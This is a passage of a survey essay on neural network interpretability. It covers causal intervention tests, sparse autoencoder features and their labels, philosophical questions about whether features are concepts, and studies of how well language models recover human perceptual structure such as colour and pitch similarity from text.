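Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that no two inputs share a hidden state and that at each layer, every possible answer can be produced from some hidden state. An unlimited map can then run the algorithm itself. It identifies the input from its hidden state, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and converts the result to a hidden state that makes the network give that answer.

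In practice, the test succeeded almost perfectly with a strong nonlinear map on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and largely succeeded on two small trained models that could not do the task. With a linear map, success approached 100% only in a fully trained model that could do the task. Interventions are therefore informative only if the map is too simple to perform the task by itself. But a linear map would miss any information the network stores nonlinearly, and there is no accepted rule for how complex the map should be allowed to be.

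Saha and colleagues use linear maps, the safer option in this dilemma, and they also tested whether the maps could produce a separation that was not already in the representation. When they shuffled the labels for content and style, the blocks in Swin-Base were not selective for either. In the recurrent networks trained on motion and colour, they scored each separation by the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. The learned maps averaged 0.26, compared with 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers and less than 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. The method also failed when it should have, for example when they tried to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's identity. These controls make it unlikely that the matrices created the separation, although the limit on stretching was loose, and some matrices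 stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others. A useful further control would be to apply the same procedure to networks with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did.

The objection is weakest against the dual-route experiments, because Feucht and colleagues disabled parts of the model and observed what it could no longer do, without using a learned map. They used the same tests to rank all attention heads, so the choice of heads could have favoured their hypothesis, but they did not use translation in that ranking.

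### Separate use of a shared state

The evidence for separation is therefore strongest for how language models use their hidden states. Some attention heads mainly pass on exact tokens, while others mainly pass on words as units, and a model can lose one ability while keeping much of the other. But both kinds of head read from the same hidden states, and these experiments do not show that a hidden state stores form and meaning in separate parts. Researchers have isolated only directions that a linear map can emphasise, and at least some of these overlap.

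"Form" also meant something different in each experiment. It meant the exact tokens for the dual-route model, sentence structure for the language models of Saha and colleagues, and the look of a painting for their vision models. The plural of a noun involves both form and meaning, since "cows" differs from "cow" in spelling and in what it refers to, and the arithmetic for noun plurals worked with both the concept lens and the token lens. The arithmetic for verb plurals, which mostly serve agreement, worked only with the token lens. This is what one would expect if the boundary between form and meaning depends on the contrast a researcher chooses, as it does in the theory of altered copies.

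A stricter test would replace the meaning block of one sentence's hidden states with that of another sentence and let the language model continue the text. If this changed the topic of the continuation but not its sentence structure, and replacing the form block instead changed the structure but not the topic, then the two blocks would be separate in how the model uses them as well as in their geometry.

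## Are the features that interpretability tools find concepts?

The experiments on form and meaning began with a distinction the researchers had chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from a network's activations alone, and people or language models name the features afterwards. Many of the names are everyday nouns such as "whale" or "bridge", which makes the features seem like concepts.

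### More features than neurons

Many neurons each respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' heads and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two activations could represent three features (dog, car and tree) by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives the reading for that feature.

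| Present in the picture | Activations | Readouts for dog, car, tree | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a dog is present, setting negative readouts to zero removes the interference completely. When a dog and a car are present, the two correct features appear at half strength, and when all three features are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

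A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write its calculation as

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)) and x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Here x is the network's list of activations, z is the longer list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions it keeps only the k largest. In the basic version, training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to minimise

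‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets their balance. In the example, both matrices would contain the three directions and b would be zero. The reconstruction for the dog alone is then exactly (1, 0), and for the dog and car it is (0.25, 0.43), which has the right direction but half the correct length.

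Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, whether or not people can name those features. It may split one category among several features, such as one for each breed of dog. A general "dog" feature may stay inactive for poodles because a "poodle" feature already covers them, a failure researchers call absorption. Things that usually occur together, such as dogs and leads, may share one feature.

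### Whales, warships and the Golden Gate Bridge

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used a dictionary of 8,192 features to study the middle of Gemma 3's vision encoder. The features they found range from surface textures and repeating patterns to trees, clothing, vehicles and human poses.

Some features in late layers cover whole families of categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared features of DINOv2 with WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category containing all the ImageNet classes that activate the feature. The feature's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that activate it. A feature that responds only to grey whales and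 killer whales has a coverage of 1, because these are the only whale classes in ImageNet. If it responded to grey whales and corgis instead, the smallest shared category would include well over a hundred mammal classes, and the feature's coverage would be below 2%.

Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original activations. Layer 36, the last of the 40 layers to be examined closely, had features for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. So the autoencoder finds categories that single neurons do not isolate, but only about one feature in a thousand matches a WordNet category this closely. The measure is strict, since one stray class can ruin the score of an otherwise coherent feature.

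Researchers at Anthropic reported language model features for Arabic script in 2023 and for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024. When they strongly amplified the bridge feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

### How labels go wrong

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show how this can mislead, using a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one picture, the feature was most active at a patch of floor in the background. They traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and found that the feature responded only if a frowning face was also present. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active at a different place from the input that activated it.

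To check the tracing, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original picture one by one. The patches picked by tracing restored the feature's activity faster than the patches where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features of every layer by hand. They found that mismatches between where a feature was active and which patches caused that activity were rare before layer 9 and affected about 14% of features at layer 22, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

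Observers also tend to label a feature by the foreground of its pictures, even when it responds to the background. If the pictures that activate a feature most all show birds on blossoming branches, an observer will tend to write "bird" even if the feature responds to the branches. To avoid relying on such pictures, Ferrando and colleagues give the vision encoder a plain white image, add one feature's direction to the hidden state of every patch, and prompt the attached language model to describe the image. For one such feature, labelling from pictures produced a bird perched among blossoms, while the white image produced a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries.

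They then took the 300 features for which labels from steering most outperformed labels from pictures at predicting where the feature is active. For InternVL3, 125 features that steering had labelled as background received an animal label from pictures overlaid with heatmaps. Hiding the inactive parts of the pictures cut this number to 19. These features were the extreme cases, and a language model sorted the labels, so the figures don't give a general error rate.

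On average, steering alone gives worse labels than pictures and heatmaps do. Ferrando and colleagues generated an image from each label and measured how often it activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, the score was 0.68 with steering, 0.79 with pictures and heatmaps, and 0.84 with both (chance is 0.5). Labels from steering also improved when a larger language model wrote them, so their quality depends partly on that model.

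### Checking features against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues began with attributes that people had already marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped wing, and looked for matching features. They scored each match by

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the feature's pictures that have the attribute and R is the share of the attribute's pictures that activate the feature. Suppose 100 birds have striped wings, one feature is active for 50 of them and for no other birds, and a second feature does the same for the other 50. Each has P = 1, R = 0.5 and F₁ = 0.67, while together they score 1. The researchers therefore allowed up to three features per attribute and counted the attribute as found if any of them was active. This solves the problem of splitting by type of bird. It would not help with a striped belly that the autoencoder represents by one feature for stripes and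 another for bellies, because there both features would have to be active.

A feature may match an attribute only because it responds to something that tends to occur with that attribute. In a second test, an image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for instance its breast from plain to spotted, and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The score is the average change in the features matched to the new attribute minus the average change in those matched to the old one. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs of original and edited pictures, and the features for "plain" switch off in 40%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1, out of a maximum of 2. In pictures of busier scenes, the generator removed an object instead.

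Trained autoencoders did clearly better on both tests than an untrained autoencoder or random activations. A popular alternative test, which measures how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another, barely distinguished the three. But every autoencoder matched the attributes far less well than linear probes trained on the same representations, so much of the attribute information that the probes could recover did not appear as separate features.

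With one type of autoencoder, matches with the bird attributes kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Most types of autoencoder showed a similar divergence on the busier scenes. A feature can therefore correlate better with a category while responding less reliably when the category appears or disappears. Both scores are averages over attributes that people had annotated, so they don't measure how many features have no particular meaning.

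The untrained autoencoder is a useful control, but it leaves the vision model intact. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. They automatically scored each feature by whether a written description of it predicted where it was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on which token it received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Such a description can be accurate but reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. A high score is therefore little evidence of learning unless the same procedure gives a lower score on a random network.

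### Concepts that fill a region

Even an accurate label may describe only a fragment of what the network represents. A curve in a picture can point in any direction, so a natural code for its orientation θ is a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). Suppose an autoencoder has N evenly spaced directions and can use only one at a time to reconstruct each point. The error is largest for a point midway between two directions, which is 180°/N from each and has a reconstruction error of sin(180°/N). Keeping this error below 0.1 takes at least 32 directions. The autoencoder's dictionary would therefore contain 32 features for curves at different angles, although the network represents orientation with a single circle.

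Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found this pattern in InceptionV1, an early convolutional network known for its curve-detecting neurons. Each neuron, and each feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, responds to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose units are blocks of several directions. The autoencoder limits how many blocks are active but allows any combination of directions within an active block. The length of a block's activation indicates how strongly something is present, and its position indicates which variant it is. One block covered curves of every orientation. About 59% of its variation followed a loop that goes round once as the curve turns through 360°, and another 18% followed a loop that goes round twice. Opposite orientations share the same point on the second loop, which would explain why some of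 the known neurons respond to both.

In DINOv3, the blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when the researchers allowed 16. One block followed the brightness of the scene as a simulated sun moved across twelve objects. Blocks also allow a shorter description of the activations than separate directions do. Specifying which one of 8 blocks is active takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while specifying a pair among 16 separate directions takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. The description must also include the coordinates within the block and whatever the reconstruction misses. When all of this is counted, the shortest descriptions of DINOv3's activations used blocks of two to four directions.

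A shape measured as three-dimensional may have fewer than three independent ways of varying, because this measure counts the directions that the shape spans. A circle spans two directions, though one number is enough to locate any point on it. Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data built from sums of circles, spheres and similar shapes, which is the structure that the method assumes. The method recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each hidden shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The results for the trained networks are more persuasive, since nobody designed those networks to suit the method.

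### Would a complete catalogue describe the model?

The strong feature hypothesis is that every step of a network's computation operates on features, that each feature is a direction, and that each has a single meaning people could understand. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Some researchers hoped to establish a network's safety by checking every entry.

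Curved regions count against the claim that every feature is a single direction, and it is also hard to choose how many features the dictionary should have. A network that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, but a larger autoencoder can learn one for each of the nine combinations instead. In the limit, it could have one feature for every picture in its training data and reconstruct the activations extremely well. A defender can answer that shorter descriptions are better, and that listing every combination or picture makes the dictionary longer. This is a good argument against splitting features without limit, but the network's later layers may not use the shortest description of its activations.

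A feature's name also doesn't explain how the feature works. An "Arabic" feature that a model uses to recognise Arabic might depend on the letters of the alphabet or on the grammar, and these are very different abilities. The defender can add the earlier features that feed into it, down to single letters, but then the explanation depends on the connections between features as well as the catalogue. Some entries might also have no meaning outside the computation. In an ordinary program, a counter that records how often a loop has run has a clear function, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or the output.

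One objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can behave as if it followed a rule that isn't stored anywhere in it. His example was a chess program. The designer of a rival program said that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's play, but no line of its code stated such a preference, which resulted from many other rules working together. A list of a network's features could likewise omit a goal or strategy that its behaviour clearly shows.

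Defenders have widened the hypothesis to allow regions as well as directions, and they can hold that some features are real but have no human name. These changes make the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to refute, as Lee and colleagues observed about the weak linear representation hypothesis. Neither change addresses Dennett's case. A more modest defence gives up the claim that the catalogue of features is complete. An incomplete catalogue can still show that a model represents a particular thing, but not that the model represents nothing else of importance.

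### From detector to concept

A dog detector is a state that is active when dogs are present and mostly inactive otherwise. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) also requires that, if part of a network represents a concept, removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Single neurons often do poorly on this condition. In one ResNet, earlier researchers had matched up to 37 units to the concept "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

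Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concept and expects that removing all 37 would make little difference. That prediction is doubtful, because if several units carry the same information, removing one does little while the others remain. Only removing all 37 together would settle whether the prediction is right.

A feature that passed this test might still be only a detector that the network uses, because the generality constraint also requires the network to be able to recombine a concept freely. A sum of the features "dog", "chases" and "cat" would not show which animal chased the other. The network could distinguish the two cases with a fused feature for a dog that chases, but it would fail the constraint if it could not also represent a dog being chased. To pass, it would need something like a "chaser" direction that combines equally well with "dog",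 "cat" and animals it had never seen chasing.

A stricter test is whether the model can use the feature to draw inferences. Suppose a language model reads about a pet cat, and an experimenter replaces the "cat" feature with the "dog" feature. If the model has a concept of dogs, it should conclude that the pet barks and cannot be the mother of the kittens next door, and it should still conclude that the pet is a mammal. If the only effect is that the word "dog" becomes more likely, the feature merely promotes a word. The bridge feature changed far more than one word, but it led the model to claim to be a bridge, which is not a sound inference from the concept of a bridge.

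The white-image experiments don't settle this either. They show that a vision feature can determine what a language model writes about, but the language model does any reasoning that follows. Freiesleben reports an intermediate position from the philosopher Florian Boge, who holds that networks develop "functional concept proxies". These play a concept's role in inference in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. This description fits a "dog" feature that supports the right label and a few correct conclusions but fails when the questions change.

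### What makes a state about dogs?

All these tests assume that the feature is about dogs and not about, for example, fur. Philosophers disagree about what determines what a state represents. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets that move past it. On causal theories, the brain state that triggers the snap represents the usual cause of the snap, a small, dark, moving thing. Ruth Millikan and others look to how the rest of the animal uses the state. On their view, it represents food, because snapping helps the frog only when it catches food.

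The two approaches attribute a network's mistakes to different parts of the network. Suppose a feature responds to the texture of elephant skin, and later layers use it to classify images as elephants. Given a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the network wrongly outputs "elephant". If a feature's content is determined by what causes it to activate, the feature has correctly represented a texture and the error is in the later layers. If its content is determined by how later layers use it, the feature itself has misrepresented the cat as an elephant.

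Causes alone may also fail to determine what a direction represents, as with the photographs labelled "kitchen". If, as in Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the training pictures, a direction that separates them from other objects could represent either basketballs or orange. Testing it with a white basketball and an orange fruit would show only what activates it now.

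Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, combine causes and effects by asking what place a state has in a causal model of the whole computation. Their example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, and it outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. A small neural network does the same task, and two of its hidden units are

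H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the first two inputs match, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1. Identifying a match takes both units, because H₁ is also 0 for the inputs (0, 1). An intervention confirms that the pair represents the match. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first check succeeds, the second fails, and the output is 0. If an experimenter replaces H₁ and H₂ with their values from a run in which the first two inputs differ, both checks fail and the output becomes 1, as it would in the circuit. The pair represents "the first two inputs match" because it has the same causes and effects as that step of the circuit.

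On this account, a label depends on a hypothesis about the rest of the network, and more than one hypothesis may fit. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit, in which one variable records whether the first two inputs match and a second already holds the final answer. No variable records whether the last two inputs match, but the experimenter can work this out from those two variables. If the experimenter redefines the variables accordingly, this circuit qualifies as an implementation of the first one. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks, where any algorithm for a task fits if the map between the network and the algorithm is flexible enough.

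To test a "dog" feature, an experimenter would therefore first have to propose a causal model, for example one in which "dog" and "fur" are separate steps with different consequences. The experimenter would then swap the value of each step between pictures of dogs, bears and hairless dogs, using a map from the network to the causal model that is too simple to do the classification itself. If the network's answers changed as the causal model predicts for "dog" and not as it predicts for "fur", the label "dog" would be justified for that network and that task.

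## How much of the structure of perception can be learned from text?

A language model trained only on text receives no light or sound, so anything it represents about red must come from how people write about red. Text could still convey how colours relate, for example that orange lies between red and yellow. Psychologists measure such relations by asking people how similar two colours, tones or tastes are, and researchers can ask a model the same questions.

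### Rating colours, tones and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The models received only text. The prompts gave tones as frequencies in hertz, flavours as names, and colours as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). Each prompt also included three example pairs with human ratings. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

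| Sense | Stimuli | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 14 colours of the spectrum | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speech sounds | 16 consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Ratings from one half of the human raters correlated with those from the other half at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

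Multidimensional scaling turns such ratings into a map on which similar items lie close together. GPT-4's ratings of an extended set of 23 colours produced the colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings of tones produced a spiral in which each turn is an octave, a doubling of frequency. In both the models' ratings and those of Western listeners, similarity falls as two tones move apart in pitch but jumps at the octave.

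Some of these results require little knowledge of perception. The loudness stimuli differ in only one number, so a model could do well by rating pairs as less similar the more their numbers differ. That rule fails for the octave, because it would make 440 Hz more similar to 831 Hz than to 880 Hz.

Marjieh and colleagues also asked people and models to choose among 15 colour names for each of 330 colours. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. GPT-4 therefore categorised the same hex codes differently in Russian and English, as people do with colours, though its boundaries differed slightly from theirs.

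### Matching colours without labels

A correlation between two sets of ratings assumes that the model's red corresponds to people's red, and it can be high when only the broad groupings agree. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a stricter test. They removed the labels and let an algorithm match the colours by their distances alone. It looks for the matching that minimises

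Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where D_ij is the dissimilarity of colours i and j for people, D′_kl is the dissimilarity of colours k and l for the model, and Γ_ik is the weight with which the algorithm matches i to k. The researchers used the labels only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

For example, suppose people rate the differences between four colours, putting red and orange 2 apart, blue and turquoise 3 apart, red and blue 6 apart, and the other three pairs 7 apart. A model gives the same ratings, but its colours are unlabelled. The pair 2 apart must be red and orange, and the pair 3 apart must be blue and turquoise. The pair 6 apart must be red and blue, which leaves orange and turquoise as the other two.

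Suppose a second model puts orange and blue 6 apart and red and blue 7 apart, and otherwise agrees with people. With the labels in place, its ratings correlate with people's ratings at 0.96. But the correct matching leaves a squared error of (6 − 7)² + (7 − 6)² = 2, while swapping red and orange leaves no error. The algorithm therefore swaps them and gets only half the colours right.

Kawakita and colleagues applied the method to 93 colours, using ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They gave the models hex codes without any example ratings. They also included two standard colour spaces. RGB gives the amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB is designed so that distances approximate perceived differences. The table compares each with the people who had typical vision.

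| | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The algorithm matched about 1% of the colours between GPT-4 and the colour-blind group, which is about what guessing would achieve. By both measures, GPT-4's ratings were closer than those of colour-blind people to the ratings of people with typical vision. This finding concerns judgments of colour, not experience, although some philosophers define colour experiences by their places in such a structure, which they call a quality space.

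Low matching rates are harder to interpret than high ones. A colour wheel looks much the same after a small rotation, so a slight distortion can make a shifted matching fit best, which makes nearly every match wrong. GPT-3.5's mismatches were mostly between similar colours. The gap between 12% and 91% therefore exaggerates how much the two models differ.

GPT-4 is also an imperfect test of learning from text, because OpenAI trained it on images too. Two results suggest that the images contributed little to its colour ratings. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the average of the older models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16). When Kawakita and colleagues showed a version of GPT-4 the actual colour patches, it matched people slightly less well than it did with hex codes.

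### Could the models be repeating published descriptions?

A model might produce the colour wheel because its training text describes it. That text might even have included the human ratings, since the colour, loudness, taste and timbre data all came from earlier publications. Marjieh and colleagues therefore collected new ratings for pitch and consonants, which the models could not have memorised, and GPT-4 matched these as closely as the agreement between people allows.

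A model tested on unpublished ratings cannot have memorised the answers, but it could still have memorised a theory that predicts them. Musicians and psychologists have written a great deal about octaves, and a model that applied a textbook rule would pass the test. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios for tones, and places in the vocal tract for consonants. These explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at its ratings, but they show that it had the theory available. A stronger control would use a regularity in human perception that nobody had described when the model was trained.

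The two colour spaces test the more specific possibility that GPT-4 simply calculates distances in RGB or LAB. If it did, its ratings should match people's as poorly as those spaces do, but they match better. This rules out direct copying but not every use of a colour space. The alignment depends on the sizes of the distances, while the correlation that Kawakita and colleagues used depends only on their order. If people give nearly the top rating to all very different colours, a model that calculated LAB distances and compressed the large ones could align with people's ratings much better than LAB itself does.

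Text can also carry something close to a measurement of colour. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that the code of web pages contains hex colour codes alongside words describing what the page shows. A model can therefore connect "lemon" with particular shades as well as with the word "yellow". They had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from fruits to values such as justice. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.93 between two groups of people. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts, and was close to the human level for "lion" but not for "boat".

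A model that learns colour from text therefore has more than verbal description to learn from, because software has already converted colours into numbers and placed them next to words. Web pages contain no comparable code for the smell of a rose or the movement of a torso.

### Senses and movements

Evidence on smell and movement comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compares people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models. Seven of the rated dimensions, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is, do not refer to a particular sense or body part. Six concern the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concern actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

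The researchers checked whether a model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| | Not tied to a sense or body part (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
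| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The decline is different when the dimensions of each kind are combined and the models are judged by which words they place close together. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower on the senses than on the first kind of dimension (by 0.13 standard deviations), but much lower on movement (by 1.87). For Google's two models, it was more than two standard deviations lower on both, so the weakness on movement is the more consistent finding. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about the movements involved in using things, or that learning about movement may require a body. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

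The failures are surprising in one respect, because the questions are not about what anything smells or feels like. A model can answer that people experience flowers by smelling if it has learned that flowers have a scent, which text can easily convey. The task measures knowledge of which senses and movements matter for a thing, while the colour wheel measures how the qualities within one sense relate to each other, so a model could do well on either task and badly on the other.

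GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The ratings from the models trained with images matched human ratings better mainly on the visual dimension and on dimensions correlated with it in human ratings, such as how easily a person can imagine something. The strength of a dimension's link to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so Xu, Peng and colleagues treat this as an association. GPT-4 showed no special gain in the colour ratings, perhaps because hex codes already describe colours precisely and left less for images to add.

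### Recognising sensory content and producing it

Rating tasks name the sense or feeling in question, so they do not show whether a model would mention it unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with abstract nouns, which have no single object that people can see or touch. A person asked what "art" brings to mind, for example, might name a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The study asked 21 models to give four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. A language model then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association.

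For each word, the researchers calculated the share of a model's answers and the share of people's answers that fell into each of four categories. They correlated the two shares across all the words for each category and averaged the four correlations. No model scored above 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would score about 0.97 with each other. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best models reached 0.33 and people 0.91. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but often for different words.

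The same models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover this information when asked for it but do not draw on it as people do when answering freely.

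Sorting the answers of three models by hand changed the average correlation by only 0.014, so the automatic sorting does not explain the gap. A more serious concern is that the models may have interpreted the task differently from people. Companies train chatbots to give informative answers, so a model asked about "justice" may list properties found in a definition, while a person mentions a personal memory. The models also answered in English, whereas the words in the first experiment were originally German. The results clearly show that models and people respond differently, but they are weaker evidence about what the models represent.

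### From answers to activations

Researchers outside OpenAI could not inspect GPT-4's activations, so the close match in colour ratings does not show that the model has an internal colour wheel. It might compute each rating separately. Studies of open models have examined the activations directly.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the text-only model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its hidden states as it was about to name the thing described. They used these hidden states to predict people's choices in the odd-one-out task that Mahner and colleagues used for vision models. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and a limit of 67.7% set by disagreement among people. The hidden states also predicted people's ratings of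 properties such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 category-property pairs.

The hidden states differed most from human judgments on colour, followed by texture and shape. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this to the case of people blind from birth, who learn about colours mainly by inference and know different things about them than sighted people do. Part of the gap may simply reflect the odd-one-out task, in which people saw photographs while the model was given descriptions. A description of a car does not include the colour of the particular car in the photograph.

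Two studies of colour found similarity structures like people's, but mainly in the earlier parts of the models. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave hex codes to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared the distances between hidden states at each layer with human similarity judgments. The match was weak in the first layers, strongest at an intermediate layer and weaker again towards the end. In Llama-3-8B, the best layer arranged the colours in a circle. Among the other domains tested, tones formed an arc, emotions kept their structure into later layers, and the results for taste were noisy. Because a hex code specifies a colour's composition, the colour results show that a model can turn the code into something like a colour wheel, which is a weaker finding than learning the wheel from descriptions.

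Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used names that people had given to colours, such as "dark green". They scored, from 0 to 1, how well similarities between the models' hidden states for these names matched similarities between the colours in LAB colour space. In samples of 122 English names, the best layer in each of the five text-only models scored only 0.20 to 0.26, and scores fell towards the output. Scores peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for names with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", and at 0.07 to 0.10 for names without one, such as "dull teal".

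In three of the models the score was highest at layer 0, so the resemblance to LAB was already present in the static embeddings of words like "red" and "green". The peak probably came later in Singh and Chopra's experiment because a model has to combine the digits of a hex code before they identify a colour.

Linear probes gave much more favourable results than the similarity scores. A probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy. This is consistent with a weak match to LAB, since a property can be linearly decodable even if the distances between representations don't reflect it. Loyola and colleagues also claim that layers closer to LAB give better probe results, and report a correlation of 0.70 for one model on one set of names. But only 12.5% of their 120 correlations were statistically significant, and about 5% would be significant by chance,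 so the general claim has little support.

None of these colour studies intervened on activations to test whether the models use this structure. Chlapanis and colleagues did so in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity followed human ratings of sensory, motor, emotional and social content, then fixed one feature at a time at an artificially high value while the model listed associations. Fixing the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and fixing the sensory feature raised the share of answers about the senses and movement by 5.3 points. This shows that the features can influence what the model writes, but not that the model normally relies on them. The researchers also note that the intervention does not close the gap between the model and people.

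## Do models trained on images and on text form the same abstractions?

Language models can learn a rough colour wheel from text, and a similar one can be built from photographs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) counted how often colours appear near each other in small pictures and placed colours that often occur together close to one another. The resulting map resembled both the arrangement in language models and the one in human perception. They use this case to illustrate a much broader argument that the representations of neural networks converge on a single statistical model of the world as the networks improve, whatever kind of input they learn from. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside; pictures and sentences correspond to those shadows.

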